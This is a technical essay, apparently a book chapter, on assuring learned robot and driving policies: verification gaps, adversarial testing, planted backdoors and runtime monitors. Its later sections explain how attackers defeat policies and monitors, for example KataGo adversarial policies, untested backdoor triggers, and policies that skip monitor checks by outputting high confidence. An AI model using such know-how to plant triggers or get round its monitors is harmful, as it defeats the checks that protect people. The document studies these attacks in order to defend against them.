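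Some developers learn the model of the machine from data, which adds another source of error. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) bound how wrong a learned function could be, and their bound grows with the distance from the nearest training data. It is a worst-case bound only if the developer knows how fast the real function can change. They report that their previous method violated its error bounds at a rate of up to 8.2%, and that the new method avoids these violations. In a control experiment with several moving agents, the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%, so the better error bound did not prevent every collision.

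A proof may cover too small a set of inputs to be useful. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of the original. That leaves 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, of the starting region. The cruise-control proof covers only cars that start at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, behind a car that brakes in one particular way. These are reasonable tests of a tool, but a buyer who read only that the controller was "verified" would assume the proof covered far more conditions.

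The set may even be empty. For example, if someone enters a distance in centimetres where the network expects metres, there may be no state that satisfies all the conditions. Any property holds for every member of an empty set, so the verifier will report a proof. Checking that a few real encounters belong to the set catches this mistake.

Computers also round numbers, whereas most proofs assume exact arithmetic. In the small network above, y = 2x₂ whenever x₁ ≥ x₂, so a positive x₂ should give a positive y. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁻⁸, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ round to 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the computer returns y = 0.

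The VNN-COMP organisers have struggled with such cases. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run counterexamples on a fixed version of the software, and the inputs must meet their conditions exactly. If the output meets its conditions only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary still depend on how the computer runs the network. A developer can avoid most of the problem by proving the property for the version of the network that the robot runs, with a margin larger than any rounding error.

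The verifier itself may contain mistakes. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Not all developers claim that their tools are sound. SobolBox may report that a property holds after an extensive search for violations, a result its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Two other tools offer a probabilistic mode for large networks. Before relying on a "verified" result, an assessor should find out which method produced it and, if possible, repeat the proof with an independently written tool.

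Finally, the property may not capture the hazard. The robot might always stop with its bumper half a metre from a person, but be carrying a pipe that sticks out 60 centimetres. The VCAS benchmark has a similar gap. Its property covers the first ten seconds, but the two aircraft remain horizontally separated until 25 seconds, so neither a proof nor a counterexample shows whether they collide.

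## What adversarial testing can and cannot show

Developers can rarely prove a worst-case claim about a policy that uses a camera, but they can ask people to try to break the policy. This adversarial testing is a deliberate search, within a stated threat model, for inputs that make the policy fail. Finding a failure can disprove the worst-case claim, whereas finding none gives it only limited support.

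Suppose the claim is that the warehouse robot hits no one in any encounter in the set X. If testers find one encounter in X where it hits someone, the claim is false, however many other encounters went well. The testers should confirm that the encounter belongs to X, that they used the policy version named in the claim, and that the failure is not a simulator error. They should also repeat the run. If the policy acts partly at random and fails in only three of ten repeats, the claim is still false.

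The same encounter doesn't refute a failure-rate claim, because the developer still has to estimate how common the failure is.

A search that finds nothing supports the worst-case claim only as far as the search was strong. Let h be the probability, before the search, that X contains a failure, and let d be the probability that the search would find a failure if there were one. After a search that finds nothing,

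P(X contains a failure) = h(1 − d) / ( h(1 − d) + 1 − h )

Here h is the probability, before the search, that a failure exists, and d is the probability that the search finds a failure if one exists. If h is 0.5, a search that finds nothing reduces the probability that a failure exists to 9% when d is 0.9, but only to 44% when d is 0.2. If h is 0.99, which seems reasonable for a large vision network and a set that includes every printed pattern, a search that finds nothing still leaves a 91% chance that a failure exists, even when d is 0.9.

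### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a well-documented example of a policy that is excellent on average but loses reliably to an adversary. It plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on it by an *adversarial policy*, an opponent trained to beat one particular program rather than to play well in general. The attack exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge whether its own ring-shaped groups of stones are safe.

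*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. That version used 4,096 search steps per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Human experts can copy the attack, and novices can easily learn to defend against it.

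KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the training data, and the original adversary stopped winning. The attackers then trained their adversary further against a defended version. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 7% to 33%.

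Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour the defender, because the program starts out far stronger than humans and the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. They tested later versions of KataGo, and also trained one of their own through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve:

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
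|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | New attack that does not use rings | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Ring attack, trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
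| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The new attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training its defended opponent, and the final-round attacker used 26%. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that version too.

The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that much more training of this kind might eventually make an attack impractical to find. These experiments are too old to show how a Go program built in 2026 would perform, but they show that repeating an old test can be misleading. A tester who used only the original attacker against the defended KataGo would have recorded no losses and might have called the program robust.

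The warehouse robot's developer could make the same mistake by adding chequered vests to the training data, testing the new policy on chequered vests and reporting that it now withstands printed patterns. The test would show only that the policy withstands patterns much like the chequered one.

### What to report when a search finds nothing

A reader can't judge a failed search without knowing how hard the testers looked and what they were allowed to do. A report should therefore include five things:

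| Item | Example for the robot | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Any pattern printed on clothing, but no changes to the robot or its files | The result covers only the attacks that the testers could have tried |
| Search budget | Two million simulated encounters, from 20 separate starting patterns | A short search may stop before it finds a difficult failure |
| Access | The testers could read the policy's weights | A real attacker may have more access than the testers had |
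| Adaptation to the defence | The testers developed new attacks against policy 4.2 after its last retraining | A defence can stop an old attack without stopping a variant |
| Recovery of planted faults | The testers found 18 of 20 faults that a separate team had planted | This is a direct measure of the search's ability to find faults |

The budget should include staff time and computing as well as the number of runs. Tseng and colleagues treat the computing needed to train a successful attacker as one measure of robustness. For the robot, a developer could report that nobody found a successful pattern in 500 days of processor time. This is more informative than "no attacks succeeded", but a better search method could later find a pattern in a tenth of the time.

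A search can get stuck, so it helps to run it several times from different starting points. In the nine-round experiment, some attackers did poorly against the defender from their own round. The final attacker beat those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last defender.

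To measure recovery, a team outside the testing group makes copies of the policy and plants a known fault in some of them. The testers then search every copy without knowing which ones are faulty. If they find 18 of 20 faults, the estimate of d is 0.9, but with so few faults the 95% lower limit is about 0.72. If h = 0.5, the chance of a failure after a search that finds nothing is 9% using the estimate and 22% using the lower limit.

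These numbers apply to the real policy only if its faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. People tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about, so the recovery rate is probably optimistic. The rate is mainly useful for exposing weak searches. If the testers find only four of the 20 planted faults, their failure to find a real one is weak evidence that the policy has none.

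### Adversarial tests of driving policies in 2026

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) shows how much the choice of adversary can matter. It introduces ADV-0, a method that trains a driving policy and an adversary together. The adversary controls a nearby vehicle and searches for paths that lower the policy's score while staying close to what is plausible under a model of normal traffic. The score covers progress and comfort as well as safety, so the adversary can also exploit a policy that stalls at a junction or leaves its route.

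The study tested one trained policy against several adversaries in simulated scenes. The policy crashed in 16.8% of scenes when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, in 40.7% against ADV-0, and in 69.6% against a simple hand-written rule that steers a vehicle into the policy's path. Against GOOSE, another learned adversary, it crashed in only 13.9%, less often than with the recorded traffic. A developer who had tested only against GOOSE might have concluded that the policy could cope with hostile drivers.

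The hand-written rule caused the most crashes, but it and ADV-0 suit different threat models. ADV-0 is designed to keep its traffic plausible, whereas the rule represents somebody who is trying to cause a collision.

Training against ADV-0 helped. These crash rates are averages over six training algorithms:

| Traffic used in training | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Crash rate against ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
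| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% |

The improvement also carried over to dangerous scenes from real driving logs. When the surrounding vehicles could react, policies trained on recorded traffic had near misses in about 90% of these scenes, compared with 63% for policies trained with ADV-0. Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two planners that predict a path for the car to follow, from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other.

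None of these policies comes close to satisfying a worst-case claim about the simulated traffic. The percentages are useful for comparing training methods under the same conditions, but they aren't estimates of crash rates on real roads, since even the best policies crashed in about one recorded scene in six.

Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, give an adversary another input to choose. If testers change only the camera images and find no failures, they still haven't tested harmful or misleading instructions. The threat model should state who can write the instructions, and testers should search over images and instructions both separately and together.

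### Is an attack success rate a failure rate?

Some researchers compare attack results directly with the targets in safety standards. A study in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), does this for image classifiers. Meyers and two colleagues tested many combinations of attacks and defences on one network that reads handwritten digits and another that recognises small photographs. They divided the number of misclassified images by the computing time in seconds and called the result a failure rate.

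Under attack, this rate was roughly 0.1 per second for the digits and 100 per second for the photographs. Meyers and colleagues compared these rates with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second for life-threatening situations and concluded that every configuration fell far short of safety-critical standards. They argue that the rate under attack is an upper bound on the failure rate in adverse but ordinary conditions, because dust, lens flare and faulty sensors can also disturb an image.

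There is a sound argument behind this idea. Let Δ be a set of possible changes to an image, and suppose that nature picks a change from Δ at random while an attacker picks the worst one. Then

P(some change in Δ causes an error) ≥ P(a random change from Δ causes an error)

The inequality holds for every distribution of random changes. If a developer could show that at most one encounter in ten million contains any harmful change in Δ, the robot would meet its target for all disturbances in Δ, and the developer would not have to measure how often each kind of dust or glare occurs.

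An attack success rate is also a failure probability, but only for encounters that involve the attack. If a particular vest hides its wearer in 30% of encounters, the probability of failure when somebody wears that vest is 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by the share of all encounters in which somebody wears the vest gives the share in which the vest causes a failure. An owner who knows that the vest is already on sale would want to know that figure.

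But neither argument makes the attack's measured success rate an upper bound on failures in service. An attack can miss harmful changes, so its success rate may be lower than the left side of the inequality, which counts every image that has one. Meyers and colleagues gave each attack 100 images and limited computation, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack could find more errors. Real disturbances can also fall outside Δ, as when mud covers half the lens.

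Even a perfect search could give an upper bound on the failure rate that is too loose to be useful. Suppose 80% of images each have one harmful change among a trillion equally likely ones. The attack success rate would be 80%, but a random change would cause an error in fewer than one image in a trillion. The success rate measures how many images are vulnerable, while the failure rate also depends on how often the harmful changes occur.

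An average over attacks can understate the risk from a deliberate attacker, for which the best pattern found matters more. If a tester tries 100 patterns, and one always fools the robot while the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who knows the results will use the one that works, and the robot will fail every time.

The study's unit, wrong labels per second of computing, is also a problem. A faster computer processes more images per second, so it produces more failures per second even though the network makes the same mistakes. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this. Some defences improved the measured rate mainly by slowing the computer down. IEC 61508 instead counts dangerous failures per hour of operation.

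The limit of 10⁻⁹ per second also sounds stricter than it is. It equals 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the range for SIL 1, the lowest level.

So an attack success rate should not appear in the failure-rate row of a safety claim. The negative conclusion about these classifiers is still reasonable for any use where one wrong label could injure someone, because the digit network mislabeled about 1 in 2,500 images even when they were unaltered. A single successful attack within the threat model would also refute a worst-case claim, without any conversion to failures per second.

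### A "worst-case certificate" that bounds an average

Labels can confuse the two kinds of claim even in a mathematical proof. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a theorem called "Worst-case safety certificate". In slightly simplified notation, it gives

J ≤ δ + ( √2 × γ × C / (1 − γ)² ) × √K

J is the expected total safety cost in real traffic, where a collision might count as 1 and everything else as 0. δ is a limit on the same expected cost against the trained adversary, and C is the largest possible cost in one time step. K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's traffic and the model of normal traffic. The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in the experiments, gives later costs less weight.

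The inequality limits J, which is an average over many drives, so the theorem allows some drives to end in a collision. It therefore supports a distributional claim. "Worst-case" refers to the adversary used in training, which searches for difficult traffic but has to stay near the traffic model.

The proof assumes that the traffic model, which was trained on driving logs, accurately represents real traffic, and the formula has no term for any difference between the two. The paper calls this a strong assumption and limits the guarantee to events that are plausible under the model. If the model has never produced a driver who deliberately rams another car, the bound doesn't account for one.

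The theorem takes δ as given, so the developer also has to establish it. Because δ is an expected cost against the adversary, an estimate from a few hundred simulated drives has the usual statistical uncertainty.

With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, J is trivially at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The factor in front of √K is about 14,000, so even if δ is zero, the theorem improves on this limit only if K is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

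The paper lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after long training. That may not be the same quantity as K, but if K were 0.27, the theorem would limit J to about 7,300, which is 73 times the largest value J can take. The theorem could show that the expected cost is at most 10⁻⁷, the robot's target per encounter, only if K were below about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The discount also gives less weight to later harm. The simulator takes ten steps a second, so a collision ten seconds into a drive counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. An assessor interested in injuries would want to count both equally.

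The theorem can still help explain why the training method keeps its adversary close to normal traffic, but the crash rates in simulation are better evidence that the method works. A developer who cites the theorem in a safety case should describe it as a bound on expected cost and state the assumption about traffic beside it.

### Why tests cannot rule out tampering

If somebody has planted a backdoor in the policy and no test contains its trigger, the altered policy and the original produce the same results, so the developer can't tell from the results which one they have.

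Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A square of cloth with ten rows of ten black or white patches can carry 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns, or about 10³⁰. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 40 million billion years. A directed search may find some triggers much sooner, but if it finds none, that result has the same limits as any other null result.

More ordinary testing doesn't solve this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that statistical certification does not bound an adversary whose behaviour depends on the certification.

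If testers discover that the chequered pattern fools the robot, they still can't tell from its behaviour whether somebody planted the fault or the policy acquired it by accident. The developer has to fix the fault in either case, but only an investigation of how the policy was made can show whether other faults might come from the same source.

Evidence against tampering therefore has to come from the history of the policy:

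| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records for the data | Who supplied, labelled and changed each item, and when | Whether those people labelled the items honestly |
| Signed model files | The robot runs the file that the developer approved | Whether the file was sound when the developer signed it |
| Controlled training | Only named people could change the code, data or settings during training | Whether those people worked together to plant a fault |
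| Independent rebuild | The approved weights really came from the recorded code and data | Whether the recorded code and data were sound |

Provenance records are useful only if an attacker can't rewrite them unnoticed. The developer can store a checksum of each data file when it arrives, keep the checksums on a separate system, and check the files against them just before training to reveal any change made in between.

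To control training, the developer can use a computer with no outside connection and require two people to approve each change to the code. The training program should record the exact data, software versions and settings it used. These measures support the worst-case claim that no single person could have altered the policy unnoticed, but not the same claim about two people acting together.

In an independent rebuild, a second team repeats the training on its own computers from the recorded materials. If the resulting weights match the approved file exactly, that is strong evidence that nobody swapped or edited the weights after training. To tamper without breaking the match, an attacker would have had to alter both runs in the same way or alter the materials that both teams used.

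Repeated training often gives different weights, as Doran found with handwritten digits. To get an exact match, the teams need the same random numbers, the same order of training examples and software that performs its arithmetic in the same order. Otherwise, they can compare only how the two policies behave, and that comparison can miss a trigger that nobody tested.

Many developers also start from a network that another organisation has trained. The second team can repeat the developer's own training but usually not the supplier's. A fault in the starting network would therefore appear in both policies. The developer should either obtain the supplier's training records or state in the safety case that the claim depends on trusting the supplier.

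## Adding an independent safety function and combining the evidence

If nobody can prove that the warehouse robot's network withstands every printed pattern, the developer can add a simpler device that can stop the robot whatever the network outputs. The worst-case claim then applies to that device, and the developer has to show much less about the network.

### Policy, monitor and fallback

In the usual arrangement, the learned policy proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle. A separate, much simpler *runtime monitor* checks whether the action is safe. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to a *fallback*, a controller that engineers have verified by conventional means. For the robot, the fallback applies the brakes.

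Control engineers have called this the Simplex architecture since the 1990s. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft that contain complex functions, describes a similar design called run-time assurance. A *safety filter* is a variant that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one instead of switching controllers. It often uses a barrier function to do this.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when such a design is safe under any policy, even one that an adversary has written. In their version, the monitor calculates a set of permitted actions before each decision. They require that:

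- every permitted action leaves the machine in a state from which the fallback still works
- the fallback keeps the machine safe from every such state
- the policy's commands reach the motors only through the monitor, and the policy can't enlarge the permitted set.

The probability of an accident over a stated period is then at most

Γ + Σ εₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the range the monitor treats as possible. εₜ is the probability that the calculation at step t permits an action it should have ruled out, and it is zero if the calculation is fixed and correct. η is the probability that the fallback, or the analysis behind it, fails.

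The policy doesn't appear in this bound, so the developer can retrain or replace it without repeating the argument. A poor policy makes the robot stop more often but doesn't change the bound. If the period is one encounter, Γ + η must be at most 10⁻⁷ to meet the robot's target. The paper is a draft. It doesn't supply the permitted set or the fallback, so the developer must find them, which is most of the work.

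For the robot, the developer would have to show the following:

| Part | What the developer must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How often it proposes an unsafe action in ordinary use | Operating hours |
| Sensors | By how much a reading can overstate a distance | Scanner tests in dust, in sunlight and on dark clothing |
| Monitor | It rejects every action that would leave the robot unable to stop | A proof of the rule and tests of the program |
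| Switch | It acts in time, and the policy has no way around it | Timing analysis, wiring inspection and tests with a frozen policy |
| Fallback | It stops the robot within the assumed distance | Brake tests with a full load, worn pads and the worst permitted floor |

If a statistical test checks each action as the policy proposes it, repeated proposals raise the chance that the test approves an unsafe one. Suppose the test wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and the policy proposes another action after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that the test approves at least one unsafe action is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues avoid this by requiring the whole permitted set to be safe at once. They also warn against a monitor that skips its check when the policy outputs high confidence, because a bad policy could do so every time.

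Timing matters as much as the decision, because a correct command to brake is useless if it arrives late. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood give the simple channel only the critical code and run it on a fixed timetable. They calculate its longest possible running time from a model of the code and processor, because tests may miss the slowest case.

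The developer also needs a rule for giving control back. If the monitor releases the brakes as soon as a person is one centimetre further away, the robot may lurch towards them repeatedly. It is safer to wait until the path has been clear for a few seconds.

### A stopping rule for the robot

Suppose the monitor reads only a laser scanner and the wheel speed. It allows a speed v only if the robot could still stop within the distance d to the nearest object ahead:

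v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here t is the time between the reading and the moment the brakes take hold, and a is the weakest braking the developer expects. The robot covers v·t before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. With t = 0.3 seconds, a = 2 metres per second per second and d = 2 metres, the rule becomes

0.3v + v²/4 ≤ 2

The speed must therefore stay below about 2.3 metres per second for a person who is standing still.

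Suppose an attacker can make the scanner overstate the distance by up to 0.5 metres. A reading of 2 metres may then mean a true distance of 1.5 metres, for which the speed limit is about 1.9 metres per second. If the monitor still allowed 2.3 metres per second, the robot would hit the person at about 1.4 metres per second. Because the monitor can't detect an attack, it has to subtract 0.5 metres from every reading, so the robot drives about 16% slower at this distance even if nobody ever attacks it.

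A person walking towards the robot at speed u covers a further u·(t + v/a) before the robot stops. A walking speed of 2 metres per second lowers the limit from 2.3 to about 0.9 metres per second, or 0.6 with the attacker's half-metre. If the robot must also stop half a metre short of the person, the monitor subtracts that distance too.

The monitor adds 0.1 seconds to the robot's reaction time. Without it, the robot reacted in 0.2 seconds and could stop for a person who appeared 4.5 metres away, with 15 centimetres to spare. When the robot and the person each move at 2 metres per second, the delay uses up 40 centimetres, which is more than that margin. The owner would have to lower the speed limit to about 1.9 metres per second to keep the earlier claim true.

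The rule must hold at the next check as well as now. If the policy commands full acceleration, the robot will be faster and closer by then. The monitor therefore predicts the speed and distance at the next check, assuming the robot carries out the command, and applies the rule to those values.

The chequered vest has no effect on this monitor, because the scanner measures distance and the monitor treats every object ahead as a person. This means the robot slows down for boxes too.

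### Multiplying the failure rates

With a monitor in place, the developer can test the policy against a much easier target. If the robots run for 30,000 hours and the policy never proposes an unsafe action, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so less than 10⁻⁴ times an hour. If the monitor and brakes fail to prevent fewer than one in 100 of these actions, a PFD below 10⁻², the rate of dangerous failure is below

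10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

A fleet of 100 robots can collect the 30,000 hours needed with a monitor in less than two weeks, whereas the 3 million hours needed without one would take 3.4 years. Showing the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) takes about 300 demands without a failure, and engineers can create these demands by sending the monitor unsafe commands.

The calculation needs two corrections. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. To be 95% confident in the result, the developer can show each bound with 97.5% confidence, which takes about 37,000 hours and 370 demands. The product also leaves out failures that the monitor can't prevent. If the policy and monitor both depend on the brakes, scanner and computer, those parts account for 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. That leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for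 everything else, so the PFD has to be below 4 × 10⁻³.

Multiplying the rates is also valid only if the monitor catches the policy's real mistakes as reliably as the staged ones. Suppose 10% of the policy's unsafe actions happen in thick dust, which hides half of all objects from the scanner. The monitor then misses at least 5% of real unsafe actions. The rate of dangerous failure could be 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, even though the monitor passed every staged test in clean air.

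An attacker invalidates both numbers. Somebody who wears the chequered vest all day can make the policy propose an unsafe action in every encounter. With 10 encounters an hour and a PFD of 10⁻², the rate becomes

10 × 10⁻² = 0.1 per hour

This is 100,000 times the target, even assuming that the monitor fails at its average rate. An attacker who finds a coat that the scanner can't detect will wear it with the vest, and the monitor will then fail every time. The 30,000 hours and the staged demands no longer help, because the attacker decides how often the policy fails and which demands the monitor receives.

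A worst-case claim about the monitor would solve this. If no input in the threat model can defeat the monitor, it fails only when its hardware breaks. With demands this frequent, the accident rate is roughly the rate at which the monitor breaks without anyone noticing. The developer can measure that rate in the usual way, and the attacker cannot influence it.

### A channel that may be perfect

Even without an attacker, two fallible channels tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally, and p_A is its probability of failure. Channel B is very simple, and p_B is the probability that it is *not perfect*. A perfect channel never fails in a way that matters, however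 long it operates.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. The argument runs as follows:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
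3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

Step 4 wouldn't work with B's failure probability, because a demand on which B fails is more likely to be difficult for A too. Imperfection is a permanent property of B, so it gives no information about how difficult a particular demand is.

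Burns and Littlewood derive the same result for failures per hour. If the policy proposes unsafe actions 10⁻⁴ times an hour and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is again 10⁻⁶ per hour. But here the 1% is the assessor's probability that the monitor has any dangerous fault. That probability has to come mainly from proof and close inspection, because 300 staged demands can't establish it.

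#### How perfect can a monitor be?

Burns and Littlewood list four ways a claim that a system's timing is perfect could be wrong: the model of the hardware is inaccurate, the theory has a flaw, the analysis tool has a bug, or an engineer misuses the tool. One of their real examples is a method for analysing the CAN bus, a network that links computers in cars. The method was supposedly proved correct in 1994, and manufacturers used it on at least 20 million cars before researchers found a flaw in 2007. In that case it was possible to work out that no deadlines would have been missed.

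They consider it reasonable to put the chance of imperfection below 10⁻³ for a simple timing model, given good tools and plenty of slack in the tests. The robot's stopping rule is a single line of arithmetic, so a similar figure might be defensible for the rule and its program. It would be much harder to defend for a monitor that uses a neural network.

#### Common causes and related beliefs

The argument assumes that nothing defeats both channels together. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, such as a misunderstood requirement, and suggest 10⁻⁵ per demand as a cautious value. For a monitored system, they add the failure rate of any shared equipment, M:

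failure rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B

Here F_A is the failure rate of the main channel and P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the policy and monitor share a scanner that fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, M includes that entire rate.

An assessor doesn't know the true values of F_A and P_B, and doubts about them may be connected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer misunderstood how people move in the warehouse. In that case, the policy proposes 10⁻³ unsafe actions an hour and the monitor has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, both numbers are practically zero. F_A then averages 10⁻⁴ an hour and P_B averages 10⁻², and multiplying these averages gives 10⁻⁶ an hour. But the average of the product is 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is ten times higher than the product of the averages.

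Littlewood and Rushby argue that the term for common causes can account for such connections, but later authors are less sure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers will not be independent, and consider a "quasi-perfect" channel in place of a perfect one. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, also treat this uncertainty as a problem in its own right. An assessor who multiplies the two averages should therefore explain why the beliefs behind them are independent.

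#### What survives an attack

Step 4 fails if there is an attacker. Someone who knows of a flaw in the monitor will make the policy fail when that flaw stops the monitor from working, so the product is no longer an upper bound on the accident rate.

A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that no attack in the threat model can succeed if the monitor is perfect for every input in that model and the fallback works. So if the assessor puts the chance of imperfection at 1%, the chance that any attack in the threat model can succeed is at most 1% plus the chance of a common cause. A measured PFD does not support a similar bound, because a monitor that misses one demand in 100 certainly has failures for an attacker to find.

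### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

Littlewood and Rushby describe two aircraft incidents in which the choice of what to monitor, and how to respond, mattered more than the quality of the monitor. In one, in 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge was sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from arriving. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

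They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. In general, they advise taking the monitored property from the safety case instead of the software's own requirements, because those requirements may contain the mistake. For the robot, whether it can still stop in time is a better property to monitor than whether it is obeying the policy's speed command.

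The other incident was a false alarm. In 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor had been designed to treat roll rates that high as impossible, so it classified the data link as faulty and reset it. The reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

Whether a scanner reading reveals a person varies from one encounter to the next, so it is likewise a matter of reliability, even if the stopping rule is assumed to be perfect. The developer should also work out what an unnecessary stop could cause. Stopping is usually harmless for the robot, but a tall load might topple, or a forklift might be following closely.

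### Learned monitors and filters

A hand-written rule is enough for braking in a straight line. For machines with complicated movements, researchers increasingly train the monitor or filter as well as the policy, and use conformal prediction or related statistics to allow for the monitor or filter's errors. Some of the resulting guarantees apply to every state, some to each step with a stated probability, and others only to an average.

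In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) train a network to score how safe an action is, and a safety filter uses that score. The filter becomes more cautious if the scores prove too optimistic too often. In simulated tests on a car and another robot, it had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

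The theorem limits the long-run share of steps on which the score is too optimistic by more than the current margin. If that share is 1% and the robot makes ten decisions a second, the limit permits an average of 360 errors an hour, and they could all happen while somebody is in front of the robot. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. They also don't certify their fallback, which is the safest behaviour the network has learned.

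Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, aim for a bound at each step. Their filter leaves a margin for errors in its model of the machine. It starts with a large margin and looks for a smaller one, keeping a running score of the evidence for each candidate. In their example, the score rises by 5% after each step if the error stays within the margin and falls by 45% if it doesn't. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the score passes 20, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error had become less than 10% likely to exceed the margin on a step. They then allow for a limited increase in that risk later.

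The method still needs the large amounts of data that low failure rates require. A 20-second encounter has 200 steps at ten per second, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per encounter means 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step. Certifying this would take about 6 billion steps with no excess. If the developer counts only steps near people, collecting them takes 3 million hours, the same as for a plain test. Trakas and colleagues also assume that the initial large margin is safe in every state, which is a worst-case claim that the developer has to support in some other way.

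In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) flew a 38-gram quadrotor past obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second while a network learned the wind's effect. Their safety guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and only if the machine's behaviour changes smoothly, although they promise safety "at all time" in the abstract.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that trains a network to predict when a policy is about to fail, so that a drone could switch to hovering. Its theorem limits the predictor's error rate in new environments, provided they come from the same distribution as the training environments. Even if the predictor makes no mistakes in training, the theorem's formula requires at least 45,000 environments to limit the error rate to 1% with 95% confidence.

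A monitor may also have a low overall error rate but a high PFD. If the policy fails in one of every 1,000 environments, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 0.1% of environments, yet it misses every failure. To address this, Farid and colleagues derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
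| The robot's stopping rule | Every state within the stated limits | Whether the limits are right |
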